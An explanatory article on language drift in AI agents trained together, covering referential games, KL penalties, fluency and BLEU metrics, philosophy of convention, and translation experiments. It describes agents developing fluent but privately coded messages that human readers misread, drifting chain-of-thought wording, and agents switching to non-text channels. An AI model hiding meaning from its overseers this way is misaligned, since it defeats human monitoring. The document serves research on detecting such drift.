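# Fluent messages with shifted meanings: when agents trained together write English that people misread

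## English-speaking agents that learn by talking to each other

In language drift, an AI agent's messages move away from human language while the agent trains on a task. It arises when agents that already write ordinary English continue training by exchanging messages with each other, without a person taking part, and are scored on whether they complete the task. Sometimes the messages collapse into obvious repetition and nonsense. They can also stay grammatical and look ordinary while the agents come to use the words differently from a human reader.

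Suppose two agents work in a warehouse. One inspects each incoming parcel through a camera and writes a short note, and the other uses the note to pick a storage bay without seeing the parcel. Over long training together, they have come to mention whether a parcel is damaged only when its contents need cooling. So when the first agent describes a box of vaccines as "a small blue box, undamaged", the second correctly sends it to the cold store. A person covering the shift would have no way of knowing about this convention. They would read an accurate note in ordinary English, find nothing in it about temperature, and put the box on an ordinary shelf.

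The agent that writes the message is the speaker, and the agent that acts on it is the listener.

### Why researchers start the agents off in English

Much of the research uses a simple setting called the referential game. The speaker sees a target, usually an image, and sends a message about it. The listener has to pick out the target from a set that includes other images (the distractors), and both agents receive the same score. With two images, a random guess is right half the time, so a success rate well above 50% means that the messages carry information about the target. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work and lists several variants. In one of them the listener reconstructs the target instead of choosing it, and in another it can ask the speaker for more information before choosing.

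Early experiments often gave agents meaningless symbols and observed what language emerged. Several groups reported codes that people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) examined how far such results depended on the set-up. They built a world of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. An answering agent saw an object, and an asking agent that could not see it had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The two exchanged single symbols over two rounds of question and answer. The asking agent then guessed, and both agents received +1 if the guess was right and −10 if it was wrong.

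When each agent had 64 symbols, the agents scored 100% on the objects they trained on. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object. On objects held back from training, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to 3 question symbols, one for each attribute, and 12 answer symbols, one for each value. The agents could now have asked "colour?" and answered "blue", but they used the same answer symbol for different things depending on the question and the round. They again scored 100% in training, but only 38.5% on unseen objects. Each symbol settled into a stable use only when the researchers left the answering agent with four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds. Success on unseen objects then rose to 74.4%.

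The agents got a perfect training score in all three settings, so the score could not be used to tell which kind of language they had developed. A code with one symbol for each attribute value is one of several optimal solutions, and all of them earn the same reward. The experiment used a toy world and symbols with no English meaning, so it cannot show what happens to words that start with an English meaning.

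When agents pretrained on human text are then trained to complete tasks, their language starts to drift from the human language they learned. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this drift in translation agents. Pretraining had seemed a natural way to keep agents from inventing their own language, since they would start with English words in their English senses. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes pretraining on a human corpus and then fine-tuning in a simulator as a "standard pipeline" for goal-driven dialogue agents, and also reports the drift.

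Most of today's agents built on large language models also exchange information in English, as *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) observes. A reader of their logs therefore starts by assuming that the words have their usual meanings.

### What the training rewards

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of texts that people wrote. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) writes the model's prediction as p(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁ … wᵢ, c), the probability of the next word given the words so far and a context c, which might be an image or a sentence to translate. Training raises the probability of the words people wrote. The texts can be generic or close to the task, because pretraining only needs to give the agents a reasonable starting point.

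Fine-tuning then trains the speaker and listener to succeed at the task. They attempt it repeatedly, and after each attempt they receive a reward, a number that measures how well it went. This kind of training is called self-play because the agents improve by interacting with each other or with copies of themselves, without a human partner.

The usual way to turn rewards into learning is a policy-gradient method. The speaker's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the messages it could send. In each round the speaker draws a message from those probabilities, the listener acts, and the reward comes back. If the reward was good, the update makes that message a little more probable in that situation; if it was bad, a little less. For a message m sent in situation s, the oldest version of the method, REINFORCE, moves the speaker's parameters in the direction

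R · ∇ log π(m | s)

averaged over many rounds, where π(m | s) is the probability of the message and R is the reward. The listener often learns more directly. The training program knows which image or bay was the right one, so it can adjust the listener towards that answer, given the message.

The task affects the speaker's update only through R, which depends on what the listener did. No term in the expression reflects how a person would have understood the message. Suppose that, early in training in the warehouse case, the speaker happens to add "undamaged" slightly more often to notes about vaccines than to notes about books. The listener, learning from the right answers, picks up this correlation and becomes more likely to choose the cold store when the word appears. Notes about vaccines that contain the word now earn the reward more often than notes without it, so the update makes the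 word more probable for vaccines, and the correlation strengthens. Neither agent has to intend a code for this to happen. The pair might well settle on "keep cold" instead, since pretraining makes it a likely thing to write, but it would earn exactly the same reward as "undamaged".

The main obstacle to rewarding agents for being understood by a human is that a person would have to respond to message after message throughout training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, treat a human partner as the ideal source of reward but train with an artificial listener instead.

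A joint listener is an artificial listener that trains with the speaker, so each adapts to the other. The loop around "undamaged" needs this kind of listener. A fixed listener learns from human language beforehand and stays unchanged while the speaker learns, so it cannot pick up a new use of a word. A held-out listener takes no part in the speaker's training, and researchers use it only to test whether anyone outside the pair can follow the messages.

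Researchers can also put a brake on the speaker. The common one is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the speaker's message probabilities away from those of its pretrained version. The speaker then maximises

R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained policy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much the movement costs. With β at zero the speaker can go wherever the reward leads; with a very large β it barely learns the task.

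Training a single model can also leave its wording unconstrained. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) apply the term language drift to single reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning. In one of their examples, a small model they trained on school mathematics problems conflates the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They interpret this as a shift in what the terms refer to, but it could also be an ordinary mistake, and a single example is not enough to tell which.

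### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The box of vaccines can illustrate three kinds of drift, with the listener sending it correctly to the cold store each time. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency, so the note might read "box box small the the blue cold". Semantic drift is the loss of the literal match between a message and what it describes. The note might then read "a large red crate", which is good English but describes the box wrongly. The listener still acts correctly because the pair now uses those words for small blue boxes. In pragmatic drift, the note might read "A small blue box, undamaged", which is fluent and true, but a person takes it to convey something different from what the trained listener does.

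Lazaridou and colleagues, who named pragmatic drift, define it by the reading that the speaker assumes. Nobody can observe that reading directly, so they use a proxy, the joint-human gap, which is task success with the joint listener minus success with human listeners on the same speaker's messages. If the joint listener picks the right image 95% of the time and people pick it 70% of the time, the gap is 25 points. The proxy is imperfect because bored or hurried participants would also widen the gap.

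Messages with little structural drift but a good deal of semantic or pragmatic drift are troublesome because people misread them and have no reason to doubt their reading. By contrast, someone who reads "box box small the the" knows that they have not understood it. The same is true of the fragments of reasoning that Sullivan and Koller reproduce from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems; one line consists of the words "Ear illusions." The loss of understanding is even more obvious when agents don't communicate in language at all. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which two agents switched to an acoustic protocol once they detected a machine at the other end. It also describes systems whose agents pass each other stored internal states instead of text.

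Drift of this kind also differs from lying. Suppose the inspecting agent wrote "keep frozen" on a box of books to fill up the cold store. The lie would work only because the listener took the words in their ordinary meaning, and the listener would then do the wrong thing with the box. Under drift, the listener does the right thing more often than before, and the reward goes up. The human reader is still misled, though neither agent set out to mislead anyone.

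People constantly develop private uses of words, and this is not a fault in itself. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes how two people who keep talking add to the standing meaning of words from the history of their own conversation, and trains models to do the same with human partners so that they need fewer words. If two colleagues say "the usual place", a new colleague can ask what they mean, and they can answer in plain English. In self-play, there is no outsider to ask unless the researchers add one.

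### Perplexity and BLEU

Researchers need some way to put a number on drift, and the cheapest is a fluency score, which is any score of how probable a message is as English, computed without reference to what the message is about. The best known is perplexity. For a message of N tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ … w_N, a language model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and

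perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

with the sum running over all N tokens. Suppose a four-token message gets the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average negative log-probability is about 1.04, and the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower means more expected text. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* writes the formula with base 2 in place of the exponential and the natural logarithm, which gives the same number.

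Perplexity was first used to compare language models by how well they predict text that people wrote. Research on drift keeps the model fixed and scores the messages, so a speaker's perplexity rises as its messages become less like English. Some papers instead report the log-probability of the whole message, which gives the same information except that longer messages score worse because of their length.

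A fluency score is based only on the message. Checking the content requires grounding, which means linking the message to something outside the text, such as the image it describes. One way to do this is with a model that scores how probable the message is given the image.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, needs a human-written reference text with the same intended content. It counts how many of the message's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, turns each count into a proportion p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

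BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for messages shorter than the reference. Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set and report it on a scale from 0 to 100. Brandizzi lists BLEU and negative log-likelihood among the usual measures of drift in agents that start from human language. Because BLEU compares a message with what a person wrote about the same thing, it can detect a change of content that a fluency score cannot. However, it compares only strings of words. The faithful paraphrase "a little azure carton" shares one word in four with the reference "a small blue box", while "a small blue fox" shares three.

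## Why a fluency score cannot see a change of meaning

A fluency score depends only on the message, whereas meaning also depends on the situation the message describes. A speaker can therefore change which message it uses for which situation without changing the average score, as long as it sends each message as often as before. The examples in this section use made-up numbers unless a source is cited.

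Let P(s) be how often a situation s comes up, and π(m | s) the probability that the speaker sends message m in that situation. Over many rounds, message m makes up a share

P(m) = Σ P(s) · π(m | s)

of everything the speaker sends, with the sum running over the situations. If F(m) is the fluency score of a message, the average score is

Σ P(m) · F(m)

with the sum running over the messages. The second expression contains no s. Two speakers that send the same messages equally often get the same average, whatever they use the messages for.

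### Swapping two sentences

Suppose a speaker sees one of two equally likely scenes, a child on a rock or a dog on a rock, and the listener has to work out which. At first the speaker writes "a child sits on a rock" and "a dog sits on a rock" with their usual English meanings. By the end of training, the speaker uses each sentence for the other scene. Each sentence still makes up half of the messages, so the perplexity of the set does not change. The trained listener has learned the swap and is right 100% of the time, while a human reader scores 0%, worse than the 50% they would get by guessing.

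Measuring how much information the messages carry would not reveal the swap either, because they carry one bit about the scene both before and after it. One bit is the amount needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

The same holds for larger sets of messages. Suppose the speaker replaces each message m with a message σ(m), and no two old messages get the same replacement. If this relabelling only exchanges messages that the speaker used equally often, the average of any fluency score stays the same. The average of a particular score also stays the same if the exchanged messages have equal scores, even when their frequencies differ.

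When the scenes differ in frequency and the sentences differ in score, the average score usually changes. Suppose 90% of the scenes show a child, and a language model gives the child sentence a negative log-probability of 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the dog sentence 10. The average is 8.2 nats before the swap and 9.8 after it. For six-word sentences, perplexity rises from about 3.9 to about 5.1. A researcher would notice the rise but could not tell what caused it, because the score would rise by the same amount if the speaker still used both sentences with their English meanings and dogs began to appear in 90% of the scenes.

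Context limits which words the agents can swap without lowering the fluency score. If they swapped "child" and "dog" everywhere, "the dog barks" would become "the child barks", and a language model would give that a lower probability. A swap is hardest to notice between words that appear in the same contexts about equally often, such as "left" and "right", "red" and "blue", or "three" and "four", which are often the words a reader most needs to get right.

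This argument doesn't apply when the scored text also describes the scene. If a log records each scene next to its message, a language model that scores the whole entry can give "dog" a low probability after a description of a child. But this is no longer a fluency score, because it compares the message with the scene.

Agents that start from English are also unlikely to arrive at a clean swap. The listener initially reads "child" as child, so the first swapped sentence fails and gets no reward. Smaller changes in meaning are less likely to fail this way.

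### Averaging over the words

Perplexity averages over tokens, so one odd word in a long message has little effect on the score. If one word in a 12-token message falls from a probability of 0.6 to 0.01 while the other eleven keep theirs, that word becomes 60 times less likely, but perplexity rises only by a factor of 60^(1/12), or about 1.4. (In practice the probabilities of the words after it would shift a little too.) A message that scored 20 now scores 28, and two harmless sentences can easily differ by that much. If one message in ten contains the odd word, the perplexity of the whole set rises by only about 3.5%.

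The total log-probability of a message involves no averaging, so it falls by the full log 60, about 4.1 nats. But adding two ordinary words with a probability of 0.13 each lowers the total by the same amount, so the drop doesn't single out the odd word.

A wrong word that is as likely as the right one leaves the score unchanged, and a more likely one can improve it. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a colander on his head. After "a man wearing a", "hat" is far more likely than "colander", so the false description gets the lower, and so better, perplexity. If "hat" has a probability of 0.6 and "colander" 0.01, replacing "colander" with "hat" lowers the perplexity of a 12-token message from 28 to 20.

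### Choosing among true sentences

A pair of agents can also develop a private code using only true descriptions, because most images have several. In the collection of scenes that Lazaridou and colleagues used, each image has up to five captions written by people. A speaker that uses five captions equally often can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, by its choice among them, which is more than the 1 bit needed to tell two images apart.

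Suppose both images show a boy in a hat and a girl waving, but one is brighter. The speaker and listener could settle on "the boy has a hat" for the brighter image and "the girl is waving" for the darker one. The listener then picks the right image every time, but a person has to guess, because each caption is fluent and true of both images. If each image is the target half the time, the speaker uses the two captions equally often, as it might have done without the code.

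The captions of two images usually also differ in content, so any reader can understand part of what the choice conveys. The choice can convey at most 2.3 bits, counting both public and private information.

Checking the message against the image does not rule out this shift in meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues measure semantic drift as log p(m | i), the log-probability of the message m given the target image i. Both captions in the example fit the target, so both can score well. The measure does not include the distractor, as Lazaridou and colleagues point out. In their experiment with human-written captions, there was still a gap between the trained listener and human listeners, even though all the captions were true.

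### Adding a language model to the reward

Researchers can put fluency into the reward itself. Lee and colleagues, whose agents translate French into German by way of English, gave the speaker the reward

R + λ · log p_LM(m)

where R measures how well the listener did, p_LM is a language model trained on ordinary English, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The added term has the same gap as the score it comes from, since it contains the message and nothing about the French sentence. To illustrate this, the paper imagines a speaker that wants to convey two elephants and a lion. With no constraint it might send "floopy globber"; with the language-model term it might send "democracy is a political system". The second message satisfies the term perfectly well. In their experiments, too, the term kept the messages closer to English without fully preserving their content.

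A KL penalty can do more, provided that the pretrained model it refers to takes the situation as input. The pretrained policy is then π₀(m | s), and for a single situation the speaker maximises

Σ π(m | s) · [ R(m, s) − β · log( π(m | s) / π₀(m | s) ) ]

summed over messages. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(m | s) = π₀(m | s) · exp( R(m, s) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the result in this form, with an input. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof that takes a few lines. Putting π* into the quantity above turns it into

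β · log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The speaker cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the speaker's best policy for a fixed listener. If the listener is also learning, R changes, and so does the best policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the messages with the highest reward. In practice this collapse appears as repetition and lost fluency, which perplexity can reveal, so the penalty prevents the kind of damage that a fluency score would have caught.

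The formula also puts a price on each change of wording. At the optimum, the speaker prefers a new message m′ to the old message m when

R(m′, s) − R(m, s) > β · log( π₀(m | s) / π₀(m′ | s) )

Suppose that, given the earlier scene with the child, the pretrained speaker writes "child" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.0001, and the rest of the sentence is equally likely either way. The ratio is 6,000, and its log is about 8.7 nats. At β = 0.1, replacing "child" with "dog" is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.87. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the English sentence would have to be failing at least 87% of the time. In a choice between two scenes, even an uninformative message succeeds half the time, so the replacement is worthwhile only if the listener already reads "child" as something else. At β = 0.01, the required gain drops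 to 0.087, and the protection is much weaker.

The language-model term does not penalize swapping "dog" and "child". It does not take the scene as input, so it rates "a dog sits on a rock" about as likely as "a child sits on a rock", and any drop in score from replacing one sentence with the other is offset by the reverse replacement.

Both schemes give true sentences only a small penalty. If the pretrained speaker gives two true captions probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, their log probabilities differ by 0.18 nats. At β = 0.1, the less likely caption becomes the better choice if it improves success by about two percentage points.

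A small accident can then grow into a convention, as "undamaged" did in the warehouse. Suppose "the boy has a hat" and "the girl is waving" are true of both images and equally likely under π₀. By chance, the speaker uses the hat caption 50.5% of the time for the bright image and 49.5% of the time for the dark one. A joint listener that has learned these odds and picks each image with the matching probability will choose the bright image 50.5% of the time when it receives the hat caption. For the bright image, the average reward is then 0.505 for the hat caption and 0.495 for the other. At β = 0.1, the optimal speaker uses the hat caption for the bright image 52.5% of the time. If the listener learns the new odds and the two keep adjusting in turn, that share rises to 62%, then 92%, then more than 99.9%.

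Real training takes small, noisy steps, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. In this model the imbalance fades if β is above 0.5, but a penalty that heavy also limits ordinary learning. At β = 0.5, a caption that always succeeds ends up only about seven times as likely as an equally natural one that always fails.

The penalty is also the same for private choices as for helpful ones. Suppose a pretrained model uses five captions equally often. A speaker that always picks the caption a person would find most useful has moved log 5, or about 1.6 nats, away from that model, and so has a speaker that picks the caption by a private code.

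### Lewis on conventions

The idea that several codes can work equally well is much older than these agents. For David Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people do well only if their choices fit together. Lewis required at least two stable combinations of choices, meaning that nobody would be better off if any one person alone changed what they did. The usual example is driving on the right, since driving on the left would have worked too.

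The child and dog game has this structure. The agents always succeed if both use the English senses or both use the swapped senses, and they always fail if only one of them swaps. With five equally good sentences for five scenes there are 120 possible codes, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. Every code earns the same reward if both agents use it. English has an advantage only because the agents start there. If they move to another code, a human reader who relies on the English senses will misread some of their messages.

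A convention can take hold without anyone proposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. Lewis addressed this difficulty with a theory that requires no agreement, open or tacit. In self-play, agents settle on a convention through repeated rewards.

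The entry also notes that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson deny that convention helps explain language. The relabelling argument does not depend on who is right about human languages, because it uses only the pay-offs of the game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's theory arguably still the received view and extends it to single individuals, arguing that they can form conventions that coordinate their past and future selves. If that is right, a private code would not strictly need two agents. A reasoning model that reads back its own chain of thought is in a similar position to such an individual.

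### Putnam on what words refer to

Hilary Putnam used relabelling in a more radical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* illustrates with three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. Suppose a child takes "Bolt" to name Gatlin, "Powell" to name Bolt and "Gatlin" to name Powell, and thinks that "is Jamaican" applies only to Gatlin and Bolt. All three sentences are still true as she understands them, even though she misunderstands all three names and the predicate.

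In *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, Abbott and Hauser (1995) describe the stronger version of Putnam's argument, in which "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world even though "cat" sometimes refers to cherries. They argue that settling when whole sentences are true does not settle what their words refer to. A fluency score is even less able to detect a change in what words refer to, because it uses no facts about truth.

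Putnam's case differs from language drift because he changes the names and the predicates together so that every sentence keeps its truth value. Nobody could find that change by checking sentences against the world. But when a pair of agents swaps "child" and "dog", they write sentences that are false in English, and anyone who can see the scene can catch the swap. The code built from true captions is closer to Putnam's case, since checking each caption would find no error. Even that code has consequences outside the text, though, because the listener uses the caption to pick an image, while a person given the same caption can only guess which one is meant.

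Putnam intended the argument to reduce to absurdity a view he called metaphysical realism; he did not believe that reference was really so loose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he eventually gave the argument up. Lewis had replied to it in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), arguing that some groupings of things are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural ones unless something prevents it. On this view, "cats in some worlds and cherries in others" would be a poor candidate for what a word refers to.

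This reply offers limited reassurance about trained agents. The easiest way for a network to sort images may be by overall brightness or by a texture that people never notice. In one test example from Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" although it was true of both images, and the joint listener still picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the pair might have used the caption to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the pixels in the target image were darker, but they did not establish which, if either, it meant.

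### Conceptual pacts and the outside reader

Lazaridou and colleagues described what the two agents had done using the term "conceptual pact", which comes from a 1996 paper by the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark on how people choose words in conversation. A conceptual pact is an understanding between partners about how they will describe something. For example, two people sorting photographs of chairs might start calling one chair "the dentist" and no longer need to mention its headrest.

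If people do this all the time, it seems unfair to treat it as a fault in machines. A stranger who overheard the two friends would not know which chair "the dentist" was, and would do badly on a test that used their messages. The friends would still be speaking good English and communicating well. On this view, a joint-human gap shows only that the human listener was not there when the agents developed their shared meanings.

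The objection is right about the pair, and the formal argument gives no reason to call their code defective. The code may even be more efficient than plain English. But people who inspect agents' messages are usually in the stranger's position. They were not party to the pact, and they need to work out what the agents are telling each other from the messages they have.

Human pacts are often easier to recover than those between trained agents. A transcript of the two friends would probably include one of them saying that the chair looked like something from a dentist's surgery. Trained agents may have formed their pact over thousands of earlier rounds that changed their parameters, and the messages a reader sees afterwards may not show how it began. "The dentist" is also an odd enough name for a chair that a stranger would know to ask about it, while "The boy has a hat" seems ordinary, so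 a reader has no reason to question it.

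## Translation experiments, where the intended meaning is known

To show that a message has lost its English meaning, a researcher has to know what the speaker needed to convey. In translation, the speaker needs to convey the meaning of the source sentence. Lee and colleagues therefore turned translation into a game for two agents. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English message. The listener reads only the message and writes a German sentence. Both agents learn from the quality of the German translation, and the basic reward does not depend on whether the message is a good translation of the French, or even whether it is in English.

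### How the game works

The sentences come from Multi30k, a collection of photographs with captions in several languages. People first wrote the captions in English. Professional translators then produced the German versions for *Multi30K* (Elliott, Frank and Sima'an, 2016), and *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (2017) describes the later addition of French. Each photograph in the game therefore has the same caption in English, French and German. The speaker gets the French, the listener learns from the German, and the researchers keep the English for checking.

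Researchers can compare both the message and the final output with captions written by people. The BLEU score between the messages and the English captions ("English BLEU") falls as the messages drift. The score between the listener's output and the German captions ("German BLEU") rises as the pair gets better at the task. Navigation and dialogue games often have no human-written sentence for what an agent should have said at a given moment.

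Both agents had already learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks, so the messages started out as English. The agents then trained together on the captions. The listener's training raises p_B(g | m), the probability it gives to the correct German sentence g after message m. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the same probability:

R = log p_B(g | m)

If the listener gives the correct German a probability of 0.001 after one message and 0.01 after another, the rewards are about −6.9 and −4.6. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so using R directly would lower the probability of every message the speaker tried. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a learned prediction of the reward from R. A message then becomes more probable if its reward is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower. They also give the speaker a small bonus for spreading its probability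 over many words, which encourages it to try new wordings.

In early runs, nothing rewarded the speaker for ending its messages, and it kept repeating the same word. The researchers therefore limited each message to the length of the French sentence, partly because excess length lowers BLEU whatever the words mean. Lu and colleagues, who later used the same game to test seeded iterated learning, point out that a length limit also caps the drift. Without the limit, a pair might have moved further from English than the results show.

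### Better German from worse English

The scores for systems in which the speaker was also trained are averages over three runs. The language model used for the fluency reward in this table was trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
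| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, language model and image grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, German BLEU rose by about 8 points and English BLEU fell by about 15. Most of the gain in German required no change to the English. When the researchers froze the speaker and trained only the listener, German BLEU reached 22.37. Training the speaker as well added about 2 points.

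For the caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the speaker trained on the task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The listener then wrote a German sentence meaning that an older man in a black shirt looks at the table. It got the man right, although the message has no word for one. We can't tell from one sentence whether "teaching" had come to mean a man or the listener guessed, based on who usually appears in the captions it had seen.

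### Rewarding fluency and a match with the image

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the reward. The first is a fluency score from a language model trained on ordinary English:

R_LM = log p_B(g | m) + λ_LM · log p_LM(m)

The second is a grounding term, which ties the message to the photograph i that the caption describes:

R_G = log p_B(g | m) + λ_G · log p_G(i | m)

Here p_G comes from a model that had learned to match photographs with English captions, and the weights λ_LM and λ_G set how much each addition counts. Neither agent sees the photograph. If the speaker describes a picture of a child with words that fit some other picture better, log p_G falls and so does the reward. The matching model does not learn along with the agents, so it can't adapt to their private use of a word. But it can protect only the distinctions it has learned to make.

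The fullest system used both additions:

R_LM+G = log p_B(g | m) + λ_LM · log p_LM(m) + λ_G · log p_G(i | m)

Adding the language model to the task reward brought English BLEU back up from 12.38 to 21.63, and adding grounding as well raised it to 23.65. With grounding but no language model, BLEU reached only 14.20. Lee and colleagues attribute this small gain to BLEU's emphasis on the surface form of a sentence, which the grounding term does little to correct.

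Both additions also improved the German, so the pairs that stayed closer to English did better at the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the speaker's search to a more stable range of language. The speaker has to find good messages by trial and error, and a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows some 4 × 10⁵¹ possible messages of 12 tokens. The result is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that, for single reasoning models, any limit on language drift also limits the highest expected reward. Their theorem is about the best model that could exist within the limit, and the translation agents were far from the best possible, since a network of the same size that Lee and colleagues trained directly from French to German reached 30.73.

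The language model's training text mattered too. English BLEU scores were 25.05 and 24.85 with language models trained on photo captions from MS COCO and Flickr30k, respectively, compared with 21.63 for Wikipedia. Some of that difference probably comes from style. The speaker had learned its English from talks, and a language model trained on captions rewards it for writing like a caption, which is also the style of the reference text.

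Grounding might also have taught the speaker how captions sound without doing much for their content, because the matching model was trained on Flickr30k, the collection that Multi30k extends. To examine this, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on all three collections together. Even with this model, which had seen plenty of captions, adding grounding raised English BLEU from 23.60 to 24.75. Style is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, though the result does not rule it out.

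Grounding raised English BLEU by between 1.1 and 2.0 points with all four language models. The researchers found each difference statistically significant, but their test compared only one run of each system, so it could not account for variation between runs. With the Wikipedia model, the standard deviations over three runs were 1.25 without grounding and 1.91 with it, about as large as the gain. The consistent gain across all four models is better evidence than any single comparison.

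### A more fluent model that had drifted further

Lee and colleagues also used a language model trained on WikiText103 to score the fluency of the messages during training. With the task reward alone, fluency quickly got much worse, so in that case the score was indeed a warning sign.

Of the two systems with a language-model reward, the one without grounding had slightly better fluency, but its messages were further from the English reference. Choosing between them by fluency would have meant picking the system that had drifted more. The fluency score doesn't take the French sentence as input, so it can't measure lost content.

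Some of the extra fluency may have come from punctuation. Quotation marks were the second most frequent token in the output of the system with the language-model reward alone, but near the bottom of the top twenty in the human-written text. Its version of the caption about the old man was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and two stray quotation marks. Quotation marks are common in the text that language models learn from, so when the system kept writing up to the length limit, adding them probably lowered its reward less than adding another "table" would have.

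The message about the old man has also lost the word "black", and the German sentence the listener wrote from it doesn't give the jacket's colour. The grounded speaker kept the colour, writing "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

### Which words the fluency reward restored

A count of individual words suggests that the missing colour was part of a pattern. Lee and colleagues measured recall for each kind of word, meaning how often a word of that kind in the English reference also appeared in the speaker's message.

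| Kind of word | Task reward only | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | .22 | .55 | .62 |
| Full stop | .36 | .84 | .88 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | .57 | .72 | .74 |
| Nouns | .38 | .39 | .43 |
| Verbs | .17 | .18 | .26 |
| Adjectives | .32 | .21 | .33 |
| Adverbs | .26 | .25 | .29 |

The language-model reward more than doubled the recall of "to" and of full stops, and considerably raised that of determiners. Recall of nouns and verbs hardly changed, and recall of adjectives fell by about a third. The messages therefore regained much of what makes a sentence read smoothly but very few of the words that carry its content. With grounding, recall rose for every kind of word, and recall of adjectives returned to about its level under the task reward alone.

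Much of the 9-point rise in English BLEU under the language-model reward probably also came from putting "a", "the" and the full stop in the right places, since BLEU counts every word and every short run of words. This inference is loose because the researchers measured recall on sentences from TED talks but BLEU on captions.

The recall figures have other limitations. They count only exact matches, so "kid" is a miss for "child". The table omits the pretrained speaker, so it compares the trained systems only with one another and doesn't show how many content words each had lost since pretraining. All three had also trained on captions before the test on talks, so some of the missing words may be ones they had stopped using.

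Vocabulary size also changed. On the captions set aside for development, the pretrained speaker used 2,867 different tokens. Under the task reward alone, it used 3,197 but repeated tokens so often that the average message had only 9.2 different ones, down from 12.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that this speaker underused very common words because they do little to tell one sentence from another. With the language-model reward, the vocabulary shrank to 2,438 tokens and the speaker overused common words. Rewarding likely words gives a speaker an incentive to omit unusual details or replace them with ordinary ones.

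### "Punk" for "child"

In the most striking change to a single word, one model wrote "punk" where the English reference had "child". It did this for 15 of the 35 such references in the development set (43%). "Punk" was never paired with "child" in the training data, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the agents acquired the new meaning while training together.

One of the French sentences means "a child sitting on a rock". The speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" ("a child is sitting on a rock"), which matches the German reference word for word. In a second example, a toddler sits at a table eating a snack. The speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the listener's German described a child sitting at a table, but reading a book instead of eating a snack.

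The flip could have started with a chance use of "punk" for a child and grown through the same loop that gave "undamaged" its private use in the warehouse. "Punk" is rare, so the listener probably had little earlier meaning to unlearn. Nothing suggests that "child" came to mean a punk in return.

The listener may not have relied on "punk" alone, since it could also have used the rest of the message. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by replacing the word and checking whether "kind" disappeared from the German, or by counting how often the speaker wrote "punk" when there was no child in the caption, but they report neither. Still, a word that turns up in 15 of 35 cases is hard to explain as random noise.

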